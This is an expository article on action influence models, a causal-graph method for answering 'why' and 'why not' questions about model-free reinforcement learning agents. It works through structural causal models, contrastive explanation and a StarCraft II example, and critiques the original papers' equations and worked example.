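# Action influence models and distal explanations of reinforcement learning agents

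## Background: policies, structural causal models and contrastive explanations

An action influence model is a causal graph over the variables of an agent's world, in which each arrow is labelled with the action that makes it operate. It is used to answer "why did you do A?" and "why not B?" about a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). The same group at the University of Melbourne then extended it in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to explanations that also name the later action that the present one makes possible.

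### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, chosen by the task's designer, which assigns a number to taking a given action in a given state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action (Puiutta and Veith, 2020, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

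A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An action can therefore be well worth taking although it earns nothing itself, and in strategy games most actions are like that. Anyone who asks why the agent took such an action is really asking about something further down the line.

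Some agents learn T and R, or an approximation to them, and can then look ahead by simulation. A model-free agent starts without T and R and never learns them explicitly. It improves its policy from the rewards it collects. This can work well for playing a game, but it makes the agent harder to explain. The designer can at least answer "why A?" by pointing to the policy, which maps this state to A. But the policy doesn't help with "why not B?", because that question is about what would have happened after B, and nothing in the agent describes that. Madumal and colleagues give this as their reason for needing more than a policy.

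Many model-free agents learn an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows each action, and comparing the estimates for A and B gives a limited contrast. Khan, Poupart and Black tried in 2009 to build contrastive explanations from such comparisons. But estimates of, say, 7.1 for A and 6.8 for B only rank the two actions. The ranking doesn't show what about the situation makes B the worse choice, which is what the person wanted to know.

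### Structural causal models

To describe what would have happened, Madumal and colleagues use the structural causal model as Halpern and Pearl (2005) define it in *Causes and Explanations*. It consists of a signature and a set of equations. The signature (U, V, R) contains the exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines; and R, which gives each variable's range, the set of values it can take. (This R is not the reward function, which is also written R.) The set of equations, F, contains one structural equation for each endogenous variable, a function that gives the variable's value from the values of others. The causal graph has an arrow from X to Y wherever Y's equation depends on X. If the graph has no cycles, a choice of values for the exogenous variables, which Halpern and Pearl call a context, determines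 the values of all the endogenous variables.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a robot that has to bring a user coffee. Six binary variables describe the state: whether the robot is at the right location (L), whether it is wet (W), whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it has coffee (C), whether it is raining (Rn) and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot can go, buy coffee, get the umbrella and deliver the coffee. Rain is exogenous, since nothing the robot does affects it and no equation in the model yields it. The other five variables are endogenous. (The paper prints the symbols U and V the wrong way round at this point.)

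The example has a single equation, for Usr. The paper writes it as C + L, but its own text requires the robot both to have coffee and to be in the right place, and the arithmetic for that is a product:

Usr = C × L

If C and L are both 1 the user has coffee, and otherwise not.

Setting a variable, or intervening on it, means replacing its equation with a constant while keeping every other equation and the context the same. McAreavey and Liu (2023) define the operation this way in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have been true if something had been different, and we check it by intervening and solving the equations again. Suppose the robot has coffee and stands beside the user, so that C = 1, L = 1 and Usr = 1. To check whether the user would have coffee if the robot had none, we set C to 0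 and leave L at 1. Then Usr = 0 × 1 = 0, so the user would not have coffee.

Structural equations are calculated in one direction only. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in them to an assignment in a programming language. If a colleague hands the user a cup, this intervention sets Usr to 1 and removes the equation for Usr. We therefore can't infer anything about C, and the robot may well be empty-handed. If we treated the equation as ordinary algebra, we would wrongly infer C = 1 from Usr = 1.

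Halpern and Pearl developed this framework to determine which events actually caused which others. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses a simplified version of the test from Halpern's later work. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if changing the event (perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values) removes the outcome, and if no smaller part of the event passes the same test. With the product equation, C = 1 and L = 1 are each an actual cause of the user having coffee, because changing either one leaves the user without it. The distal-explanation paper instead names the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the cause. The pair correctly lists what had to be true, but it fails the minimality requirement. This does not affect the method, because action influence models take their causes from paths in the graph. In this tradition, an explanation consists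 of the causes that the person asking does not already know.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether C causes E depends on the model, so C can be a cause of E in one model but not in a closely related one. They regard this as a merit because it shifts the debate to which model represents the world better. When a causal model is used to explain an agent's actions, the choice of variables and arrows determines which reasons the explanations can include.

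The coffee model's equations also leave out the robot's actions, even though five of its variables are endogenous because those actions can influence them. For example, buying coffee changes C from 0 to 1, but a standard structural causal model has no special way to represent this. Action influence models represent it by giving a variable a separate equation for each action that affects it.

### Contrastive explanation

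Philosophers call the event to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. If the question is "Why P?" and the answer is "Because Q", P is the explanandum and Q is the explanans. Here the explanandum is always a single action that the agent either took or chose not to take.

Research on users gives some support for choosing these two questions. Madumal and colleagues cite Lim, Dey and Avrahami, who found in 2009 that people most often wanted "why" and "why not" explanations. That study concerned context-aware systems, which adapt to a user's situation, so its finding applies to reinforcement learning agents by analogy. The finding is consistent with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which concluded that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why P happened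 rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. P is called the fact and Q the foil, which is usually what the questioner had expected.

A different foil can call for a different answer. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

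The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition, which says that a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" must point to a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller turned this into a definition on structural causal models. A contrastive cause pairs the values that certain variables actually have with the values they have in a hypothetical case where the foil comes true. The actual values must be part of a cause of the fact, the hypothetical values must be part of a cause of the foil, and the foil must actually be false. The pair should cover as many variables as possible. The difference condition then requires every variable in the pair to have different values in the two cases.

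Miller's example is a toy program that sorts arthropods by their features. A bee and a fly both have six legs and five eyes, including compound eyes, but the bee has a stinger and four wings, while the fly has no stinger and two wings. If the program labels an image "bee" and a user asks why not "fly", the explanation includes the stinger and wings but not the legs and eyes.

The same reasoning applies to the coffee robot. Suppose it has bought the coffee but is in the wrong place, so that C = 1, L = 0 and Usr = 0. We want to explain why the user has no coffee rather than some. C is 1 in the actual case and would also be 1 in the hypothetical one, so the explanation omits it. L is 0 and would have to be 1 for the user to have coffee, so the explanation is that the robot is in the wrong place.

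Dennis Temple argued that contrastive questions are not special, because "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question. Lipton replied, and Miller agrees, that we can often answer the contrastive question while knowing too little to answer the other. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings cannot give the full cause of the label "bee", since legs and eyes matter too, but can explain why the label was not "fly". This seems right, and it also makes contrastive explanation attractive for software, because the contrast keeps the answer short.

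McAreavey and Liu found a fault in a later step of Miller's construction, where he moves from contrastive causes to contrastive explanations by adding a description of what the questioner considers possible. Miller based this step on an older definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern has since modified. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match would be enough to start a forest fire, and that the questioner has ruled nothing out. The older definition then yields no explanation of the fire, although "lightning" would obviously be one. McAreavey and Liu offer two repaired versions. Action influence models largely avoid the problem, because Madumal and colleagues assume they know nothing about the questioner's state of mind and borrow only the difference condition.

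### The StarCraft II match

The running example in both papers comes from StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and raise an army to destroy their opponent. The full game has a very large number of states and actions. Madumal and colleagues cut a one-against-one match down to four actions and nine state variables. Puiutta and Veith list them all in their survey:

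| Kind | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A_s | build a supply depot |
| Action | A_b | build barracks |
| Action | A_m | train a marine (an offensive unit) |
| Action | A_a | attack |
| State variable | W | number of workers |
| State variable | S | number of supply depots |
| State variable | B | number of barracks |
| State variable | E | location of the enemy |
| State variable | A_n | number of the agent's own units |
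| State variable | A_h | health of those units |
| State variable | A_l | location of those units |
| State variable | D_u | enemy units destroyed |
| State variable | D_b | enemy buildings destroyed |

The letter A stands for both actions and the agent's army ("ally units"), so A_m is an action and A_n refers to the army.

The agent earns reward for destroying enemy units and buildings. Marines attack the enemy's base and defend the agent's own, and the agent must build barracks before it can train them. In StarCraft II, supply depots raise the limit on how many units a player can have. The agent earns no reward directly for building depots or barracks. Madumal and colleagues describe the game as partially observable, meaning a player does not see the whole state, but they treat the task as an ordinary Markov decision process over these variables.

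Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a spectator asks why it did not build barracks. The agent takes one action at a time, so the fact and the foil exclude each other, as Miller's definition requires. A full explanation of either choice would trace its effects through army size to the enemy's losses, and much of it would be the same for both. Finding the difference requires knowing which variable each action changes and by roughly how much, which a model-free agent does not learn explicitly.

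## How an action influence model is built and fitted

To build an action influence model, people draw a graph that specifies which variables each action changes. Regression on the agent's play then estimates how much those variables change.

### The formal definition

Madumal and colleagues extend the structural causal model by adding the set of the agent's actions, A, to its signature, which becomes (U, V, R, A). U, V and R keep their meanings. An action influence model consists of this signature and a set F of structural equations. An endogenous variable X can now have several equations, one for each set of actions that influences it, and the function F_{X,A} gives the effect on X of carrying out A. In the StarCraft II example, each of these sets contains one action, so X has one equation for each action that labels its incoming arrows.

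To use the model, the program sets every state variable to its current value in the game. Madumal and colleagues call the result the actual instantiation. Since all the state variables then have values, the exogenous variables make no difference, and the drawn graph leaves them out.

The reward variables are the sinks of the graph, meaning the variables with no outgoing arrows. In StarCraft II these are D_u and D_b, which match what the agent earns reward for, but this match depends on how the designer draws the graph. If the designer added a count of the agent's own lost units with no outgoing arrow, losing units would be one of the agent's goals under this definition. Conversely, destroying the enemy's buildings plausibly leaves fewer enemy units to destroy later, but adding an arrow from D_b to D_u to represent this would stop D_b from counting as a reward variable.

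### The StarCraft II graph

The graph has twelve arrows among the nine state variables. One arrow, labelled A_s, runs from W (workers) to S (supply depots), so when the agent builds a supply depot, the model calculates the number of depots from the number of workers. Two arrows labelled A_m run from S and B (barracks) to A_n (army size). Together they give the equation F_{A_n,A_m}(S, B), so depots and barracks influence army size only when the agent trains a marine.

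Only one arrow, labelled A_b, leads to B. It almost certainly starts from W, since workers put up the buildings. It can't start from S, because the chain of effects that Madumal and colleagues trace from A_s would then pass through B, and their chain instead goes from S to A_n and then to D_u and D_b. The graph therefore has no arrow to show that a StarCraft II player needs a supply depot before building barracks, which is a good reason to build a depot.

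The remaining eight arrows are labelled A_a. Two of them go from A_n to D_u and D_b. The other six may go from A_h, A_l and E, with one from each to D_u and one to D_b. That would match the number of arrows, and it would make sense because the damage an attack does depends on the attacking units' health, where they are and where the enemy is.

If so, the graph needs only five equations, for S, B, A_n, D_u and D_b. W, A_h, A_l and E have no incoming arrows and therefore no equations, so they are effectively exogenous. This is not a problem as long as the program can read their values from the game, but it limits the reasons that can appear in an explanation. For example, nothing in the model describes how an attack affects the marines' health, so the model cannot produce the explanation that the agent held back to preserve its army.

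A path through the graph also spans several decisions. The path from A_s to D_u uses the arrow from W to S under A_s, the arrow from S to A_n under A_m, and the arrow from A_n to D_u under A_a. Building a depot activates only the first arrow. The whole path shows what a depot can contribute to if the agent then trains marines and attacks.

### Actions as labels and actions as nodes

An ordinary causal graph can also include the agent's action as a variable, with arrows to whatever it affects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) compares the two designs in the Vacuum world, a textbook environment with two squares. The state consists of the vacuum cleaner's position and whether each square is clean, and the actions are Left, Right and Suck.

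If the action is a node, the next value of "square 1 is clean" has three parents: its current value, the position and the action. Position is a parent because sucking cleans square 1 only if the vacuum cleaner is on it. The equation, but not the graph, shows that position doesn't affect cleanliness when the action is Left.

If the actions are labels on the arrows, a variable's parents can change with the action. Under Suck, the next value of "square 1 is clean" depends on its current value and the position, but under Left or Right it depends only on its current value. The next position has no parents under Left, since the vacuum cleaner ends up on the left square wherever it started. Someone who asks why the agent chose Suck can look only at the arrows for Suck, and this is the main advantage of the action influence model for explanation.

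Yu and colleagues describe an action influence model as a collection of |A| structural causal models, one for each action, with |A| × |V| equations in all. That would be 4 × 9 = 36 equations for StarCraft II, but the graph seems to need only five. Yu and colleagues assume an equation for every pair of action and variable, whereas Madumal and colleagues assume one only for pairs where the action has an influence. The drawn model makes no prediction for the other pairs.

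The description is useful, but it doesn't show the paths. In the model for A_s alone, the only arrow runs from W to S, so nothing connects depots to enemy losses. That connection appears only when we overlay the four graphs, as Madumal and colleagues do.

Having one model per action also makes the equations harder to learn. Yu and colleagues point out that it divides the data into |A| subsets, so each equation gets fewer examples, and that it can't work when there are infinitely many possible actions, such as applying any amount of force to a joint. They call it intractable to learn such a model directly. That seems too strong for a game with four actions and a ready-made graph, but they are right about continuous actions, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. Yu and colleagues instead fit one model that takes the action as an input, then derive the arrows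 for each action from it.

### Fitting the equations to replay data

Madumal and colleagues assume that someone has already drawn a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. They argue that specifying the directions of influence by hand is much easier than learning a full model of the environment. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), a summary of his doctoral work, Madumal accepts that specifying them by hand is not always possible, especially in fully autonomous domains.

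The fitting takes place while the agent trains:

1. At each time step t the program stores a frame (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}), containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Storing frames for reuse in this way is called experience replay.
2. It draws small random batches of frames from everything stored so far, each frame being equally likely.
3. For each frame, it updates only the equations that belong to the action in that frame. The inputs are the parents' values before the action, and the target is the variable's value afterwards.

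The third step does not use the stored reward, because the reward variables are counts in the state. The agent does not use the equations to choose actions, so it remains model-free.

Here are six invented frames from different moments in a match. Each shows only the variables that matter for its action.

| Frame | Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A_s | W = 8, S = 0 | S = 1 |
| 2 | A_m | S = 1, B = 1, A_n = 3 | A_n = 4 |
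| 3 | A_s | W = 12, S = 1 | S = 2 |
| 4 | A_m | S = 2, B = 2, A_n = 7 | A_n = 8 |
| 5 | A_s | W = 16, S = 2 | S = 3 |
| 6 | A_m | S = 3, B = 3, A_n = 11 | A_n = 12 |

If the program draws frames 1, 2 and 5, it uses frames 1 and 5 to update F_{S,A_s} and frame 2 to update F_{A_n,A_m}. The equations for barracks and attacks do not change.

With linear regression, F_{S,A_s}(W) has the form wW + b. If w is 0.2 and b is 0 at the start, the prediction for frame 1 is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 depots. The true value is 1, so the prediction is 0.6 too high. Stochastic gradient descent then moves both numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.001, w falls by 0.001 × 0.6 × 8 to 0.1952, and b falls to −0.0006. After many such steps on frames 1, 3 and 5, the equation settles at

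F_{S,A_s}(W) = 0.25W − 1

which gives 1, 2 and 3 depots for 8, 12 and 16 workers, exactly as in the table.

This procedure yields the least data on actions the agent seldom takes. This is a problem for "why not B?" questions, which always concern an action the agent did not take, because a well-trained agent may have avoided B for most of its training. Drawing from the whole store helps somewhat, since it includes frames from early in training, when the agent was still exploring.

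Any regression method can fit the model. Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees (which split the inputs into ranges and predict one value for each) and small neural networks. Training for StarCraft II took 0.025 seconds with the decision tree, 0.144 with linear regression and 3.33 with the neural network. In five simpler benchmark environments, no method took longer than half a second. The researchers judged that the neural network added little accuracy and that linear regression was adequate in most cases.

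They also list what they call a "strong linearity assumption" among the limitations of their StarCraft II experiment. The coffee robot shows what it can cost. There the correct equation was the product Usr = C × L. If all four combinations of C and L are equally common, the best linear fit is

Usr = 0.5C + 0.5L − 0.25

This linear fit gives 0.75 instead of 1 when the robot has coffee and is in the right location, and 0.25 instead of 0 when it has coffee but is in the wrong place. It also implies that coffee adds the same amount wherever the robot is. Training marines is similar, since depots without barracks produce no marines. A decision tree or a neural network can represent this dependence, unlike a weighted sum of S and B.

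### Predicting depots from workers alone

F_{S,A_s}(W) takes only the number of workers as input. Building a depot adds one to the current number of depots, but the function isn't given that number, so it cannot learn to add one to it. Instead, it can learn how many depots the agent usually has just after building one, given its number of workers. Madumal and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows from the form of the equation.

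The problem doesn't show up in the invented frames because the number of depots there rises with the number of workers. With W = 12 and S = 1, the fitted equation correctly predicts 2. But if the agent has 12 workers and already owns 5 depots, the equation still predicts 2, which implies that building a sixth depot would leave the agent with fewer than it started with. Changing the regression method can't fix this, because no function of W alone can return both 2 and 6 when W is 12.

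The designer also could not simply add S as an input to its own equation. In the definition that Madumal and colleagues take from Halpern and Pearl, the equation for X takes the values of the other variables, never X itself, and an arrow from S to S would make the graph cyclic. The usual solution, which Yu and colleagues use, is to treat "depots now" and "depots at the next step" as two variables. Another would be to predict the change in S, which would always be 1. The same difficulty affects F_{A_n,A_m}(S, B), since the army after training one more marine depends mostly on the army before.

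Madumal and colleagues seem to want the equations to predict a typical level. They write that their explanations need the "optimal/maximum value" of S in the current situation, and in their worked example S goes from 1 to 3, although one action builds only one depot. They also predict the agent's next action by finding the equation whose output differs most from the variable's current value. An equation that had correctly learned "one more than now" would be useless for this prediction, because its output would always differ from the current value by one.

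The number the equation produces is better understood as a norm, the number of depots that agents like this one tend to have with this many workers. Having fewer depots than usual may well be a sensible reason for building one, but nothing in the fitting makes the usual number the best one. The norm depends on the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game, and if the store includes clumsy early play, it averages over that too. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* criticises structural equations because they model the environment rather than the policy, which is only half true of this equation because the agent's habits affect the fit.

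### Confounding in the agent's own data

Regression shows which values occur together, which isn't always enough to answer a counterfactual question about what would follow from a change. For example, people who visit the doctor are ill more often than others, but keeping someone away from the doctor doesn't make them healthier. Schulte and Poupart (2024) use this example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* to introduce the question of when an agent can trust its own statistics. They are concerned about confounders, which are unobserved common causes of an action and its outcome.

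They argue that an agent learning from its own experience has no such confounder for its actions, since it chose each action on the basis of what it observed. The formal version says that if the observed variables X include all the direct causes of the action A, then

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

where Y is the outcome and do(A = a) means setting the action to a by intervention. In words, once we know everything that led to the choice, the outcomes that followed the action in the data tell us what the action brings about. The result extends to replay data, because the earlier versions of the policy that collected the frames had access to the same observations.

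Schulte and Poupart contrast this with a coach who watches a hockey player. The player's health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The player knows about an injury and can take it into account, but the coach doesn't know about it and may misjudge how much a shot helps.

Schulte and Poupart distinguish what-if questions ("what if I had taken a shot instead of passing?") from hindsight questions, which add a known outcome ("I failed to score; what if I had taken a shot?"). With an agent's own data, ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to answer a what-if question, but a hindsight question needs a causal model. A spectator's question such as "Why not build barracks?" is a what-if question unless it includes the outcome of the match, so conditional probabilities can answer it too.

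This is encouraging for action influence models, but their equations don't quite meet the condition that X include everything that led to the action, because F_{S,A_s} uses only W. An agent that builds depots when it is short of them chooses A_s partly because S is low. The current S also determines the next S, so it is a common cause of the action and the outcome. The program has recorded the current S, but leaving it out of the equation has the same effect as never having observed it. If the policy also responds to something outside the nine state variables, the regression has the same problem as the coach.

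A further gap is that Schulte and Poupart's result covers interventions on the agent's action, not on the state variables. An arrow from S to A_n represents what would happen to the army if the number of depots were different and the agent still trained a marine. The agent's freedom to choose its actions doesn't guarantee that this can be determined from the data.

In the invented frames, depots and barracks always rise together. As a result, all three of these equations fit frames 2, 4 and 6 perfectly:

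- A_n = 4S
- A_n = 4B
- A_n = 2S + 2B

For an agent with three depots (S) and one barracks (B), the three equations predict 12, 4 and 8 units respectively. The graph doesn't help to choose between them, since it has arrows from both S and B. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero reaches 2S + 2B, because the two inputs are identical in every frame and their weights therefore get the same updates. The program would report this equation like any other, although the weights are equal because of the starting point and not because of the game.

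Madumal and colleagues say that the data can be used to test the assumed directions of influence, but their computational evaluation instead measures training time and how well the equations predict the agent's next action. An equation can predict well and still attribute the wrong shares of an effect to S and B, as long as the two keep rising together.

More varied play would help, with some frames in which the agent has many depots and few barracks. *CausalXRL* (2026) estimates the dependencies between variables instead of starting from a given graph. It uses Rubin causal models, which define a variable's effect by comparing outcomes under different values of that variable. This comparison also needs varied data, because if the agent has never had three depots and one barracks, we cannot determine from its frames alone how large its army would be in that case.

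## Answering why and why-not questions from the causal graph

To answer "why A?", the program follows the arrows from the variable that A changes to the reward variables. It needs only the graph and the current state to do this. To answer "why not B?", it also needs the fitted equations, because it has to estimate values that never occurred.

### The causal chain for "why A?"

In an early version of their paper, Madumal and colleagues set out the search as an algorithm, which works like this:

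1. Put the current value of every state variable into the graph.
2. Find each arrow labelled A and note the variable it points to, called the head variable.
3. From there, search depth-first until every path has reached a reward variable. Depth-first means following one path to its end before going back to the last fork and trying the next.
4. Return the variables on these paths with their current values.

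The result is the complete explanans, which is the tuple

(X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_i = x_i)

where X_r contains the reward variables at the end of the chain, X_h the head variable and X_i everything in between. The small letters are the current values.

Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and has so far destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a spectator asks why. Only one arrow has the label A_s, and it points to S. From S the search goes to A_n and on to D_u, which has no outgoing arrows. The search then returns to A_n and follows its other arrow to D_b. The complete explanans is therefore S = 1 (head), A_n = 22 (intermediate), and D_u = 10 and D_b = 7 (rewards).

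The label A_s matters only for the first arrow. The values all describe the current state, so they don't show what the new depot will change.

### Shortening the chain

In a large graph, a complete explanans could contain dozens of variables and overwhelm the person who asked. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, (X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_p = x_p). It keeps the rewards and the head variable but replaces X_i with X_p, the variables in the chain that lead directly to a reward variable. They describe this informally as keeping the first and last arcs of the chain.

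For the supply depot, the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one, because A_n is the only intermediate variable and it leads directly to the rewards. The two differ if we add the missing arrow from S to B. The chain for A_s then includes the path S → B → A_n → [D_u, D_b], so the complete explanans contains both B and A_n, but the minimally complete explanation drops B. A newcomer to the game would probably have found B the most useful part, since it is the next thing the depot makes possible.

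Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that one could use other rules to choose which intermediate variables to keep, such as rules based on what the person already knows. Madumal's doctoral summary describes work on adjusting the level of detail in this way.

Their reason for keeping the two ends comes from psychology. They cite a 1997 study by John McClure and Denis Hilton for the claim that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. In the model the goals are the rewards, but a reward alone is only a number, so they add the variables that directly produce it, which a person can interpret as a goal. The head variable gives the immediate reason for the action.

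McClure and Hilton's finding was more limited than this suggests. Their study, subtitled "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", found that people preferred goals as explanations of common events but judged preconditions to be as good or better for extreme events. A precondition is something that must hold before an action is possible, such as having the money to buy a car. *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?* (McClure, Hilton and colleagues, 2001) also cites research showing that the framing of the question influences which kind of explanation people choose.

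A minimally complete explanation omits the preconditions of the current action. The search starts at the variable the first arc points to and only moves forward, so it never reaches W, the number of workers. Madumal and colleagues' informal description keeps both ends of the first arc, which would include W, but their formal definition and example leave it out.

### Comparing two chains for "why not B?"

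To answer "why not B?", the program needs the values the variables would have if the agent did B instead. Madumal and colleagues call this set of values the counterfactual instantiation. Variables that come before B in the graph keep their current values. The program uses the structural equations to calculate those that come after B, one at a time along B's causal chain, with each result used as an input to the next equation. This is called forward simulation.

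The program then compares the minimally complete explanation of A, which uses current values, with that of B, which uses counterfactual values. It keeps only the parts that differ, as the difference condition requires, and adds the reward variables of A to form a minimally complete contrastive explanation.

In the paper's example, the agent is in the state above and has built a supply depot. The question is why it didn't build barracks. The causal chain for building barracks is

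B → A_n → [D_u, D_b]

The actual instantiation, m, consists of the current values of the variables. The counterfactual one, m′, is the same except that it has three supply depots instead of one.

The contrastive explanation is therefore the tuple ([S = 1], [S = 3], [D_u = 10, D_b = 7]). A simple template turns it into a sentence that omits the numbers 1 and 3. The sentence begins "Because it is more desirable to do action build supply depot", then gives having more supply depots as the immediate reason and having more destroyed units and destroyed buildings as the goal.

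The template has three slots, for the action, the variable to increase and the goal. It works poorly for attacks because the arrows labelled A_a point straight to D_u and D_b, which are also the reward variables. The answer to "why attack?" is then that attacking is more desirable in order to destroy more units and buildings, as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The useful reasons, such as the size of the army, are at the tails of those arrows, which the search doesn't cover.

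### Checking the example against the definitions

The example does not follow from the definitions. To see why, we need some equations, which the paper does not print. Here are some invented ones, with the army's health and all locations held fixed:

- F_{S,A_s}(12) = 3
- F_{B,A_b}(12) = 3
- A_n = 6S + 8B
- D_u = 0.5A_n − 1
- D_b = 0.5A_n − 4

With S = 1 and B = 2, the last three give 22, 10 and 7, the values in the current state. The equation for S gives 3, the value in m′. (The equation fitted to the invented frames earlier would give 2, so the paper's agent must have had a different one.)

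| Variable | Current state m | Paper's m′ | Barracks, by the definition | Depot, simulated the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| S | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A_n | 22 | 22 | 30 | 34 |
| D_u | 10 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| D_b | 7 | 7 | 11 | 13 |

S is not in the chain for building barracks, so simulating that action cannot change it. But S is the only variable that changes in m′. The four variables in the barracks chain, which the simulation could have changed, keep their current values.

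The definition would also have produced a bad answer here, because it would contrast an army of 22 with an army of 30, which favours building barracks. It uses current values for the action taken and simulated values for the alternative, so the alternative looks better whenever the simulation predicts growth. Simulating both actions would be fairer, and with these equations it would favour the depot by 34 units to 30. If the barracks equation gave 2 instead of 3, the simulation would change nothing, and there would be no contrast to report.

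The 3 in m′ most likely comes from F_{S,A_s}, the equation for the action that the agent actually took, because no other equation in the model predicts S. The program also seems to have stopped after that one equation, since the extra depots would normally have changed A_n as well. The example therefore works if we read the method as comparing the current value of the variable that A changes with the value its equation predicts. The agent has one depot and agents like it with 12 workers tend to have three, so it builds another.

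This is a reasonable answer to "why build a depot?", but it doesn't mention barracks. To explain why the agent built a depot rather than barracks, it would also need to include the fact that the agent is not short of barracks. The early version of the paper included this in a similar example, where the agent trained a marine and the question was again why it did not build barracks. That explanation began with the number of barracks, which was 2, "which is optimal". If we add this to the supply-depot example, the agent is two depots short of its usual number and no barracks short, which does explain the choice. It also fits how Madumal and colleagues predict the agent's next action from the largest such gap. This seems the best repair, but the published sentence covers only the depots.

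Madumal and colleagues also describe the counterfactual instantiation informally, as the "optimal" conditions under which the agent would choose B. S = 3 would then mean that the agent would have built barracks if it had already owned three depots. This would be a better answer for the spectator, and Miller's theory of contrastive causes supports this kind of claim. He proves that setting a consistent set of all the contrastive causes to their hypothetical values makes the foil true and the fact false. For example, if we take away the bee's stinger and give it two wings, the program labels it "fly".

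An action influence model cannot pass this test. Its actions are labels on arrows, so no equation calculates which action the agent would choose with three depots. The definition also holds everything before B at its current value, so it rules out searching for a state in which the agent would choose differently. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* later redefines both kinds of explanation using a decision tree that imitates the policy, on the grounds that the structural equations describe the environment rather than the policy. Its answer to the same question contrasts two values of B.

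### An intersection where a difference is meant

The formula for the contrastive explanation contains a separate mistake. It defines X′ as the largest set of variables in A's explanation for which

(X′ = x′) ∩ (Y′ = y′) ≠ ∅

where Y′ = y′ comes from B's explanation. An intersection contains what two sets have in common, and this one must not be empty. With the values in m′, the two explanations are

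- build supply depot: {S = 1, A_n = 22, D_u = 10, D_b = 7}
- build barracks: {B = 2, A_n = 22, D_u = 10, D_b = 7}

The two explanations share three elements, and the condition requires only one. The largest qualifying set is therefore the whole explanation for the depot. If the explanations shared no elements, no set would qualify, even though they would differ completely.

Madumal and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, because they write that they explain only what differs. Miller's version of the difference condition, which they cite, requires the intersection to be empty. Two later surveys, Puiutta and Veith's and *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), also describe the step as finding the differences between the chain for the actual action and the chain for the alternative.

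Changing ≠ to = is still not enough to produce the paper's answer. Miller compares the same variables under two sets of values, but the two explanations here contain different variables. The barracks explanation has no value for S, so there is nothing to compare S = 1 with. If we list only what differs between the two chains, we get S for one and B for the other, which would tell the spectator only that building a depot affects depots and building barracks affects barracks.

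What works is to take the variables in the chain of the action taken and compare their values in the two instantiations:

X′ = {X in the chain of A : the value of X in m ≠ the value of X in m′}

For the supply depot, this keeps S, which differs (1 against 3), and drops A_n, which is 22 in both. D_u and D_b don't differ either, but they stay in the final tuple because the definition adds the reward variables of A separately.

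### What such an answer claims

With these repairs, the answer means that building a depot raises a variable that is below its usual level, and that a path leads from this variable to the agent's goal. The template's phrase "more desirable" implies more than this, but the program never compares the two actions' expected rewards. It produces the same sentence whether the agent estimates 7.1 for the depot and 6.8 for the barracks, or 7.1 and 0.5. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues used for explanation in 2019, by contrast explains the preference for one action over another by the differences in their expected rewards.

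The explanations also leave out the probability of success. A regression usually predicts roughly the average outcome. If an attack is equally likely to destroy eight enemy units or none, the regression will predict about four, just as it would if every attack destroyed exactly four. The search for the causal chain doesn't use probabilities, so an explanation can cite a path that seldom works.

The answer also omits rival paths to the same goal. Barracks contribute to D_u and D_b through A_n, as depots do, so the part of the sentence about the goal is just as true of barracks. A strict difference condition would remove that part, but Madumal and colleagues keep it because of the psychological arguments for mentioning goals. The comparison also drops A_n, although army size connects depots with destroyed enemies. Someone who doesn't know the game may well wonder how a supply depot could destroy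 anything. In their user study, the researchers displayed the relevant part of the graph beside the text, which would help.

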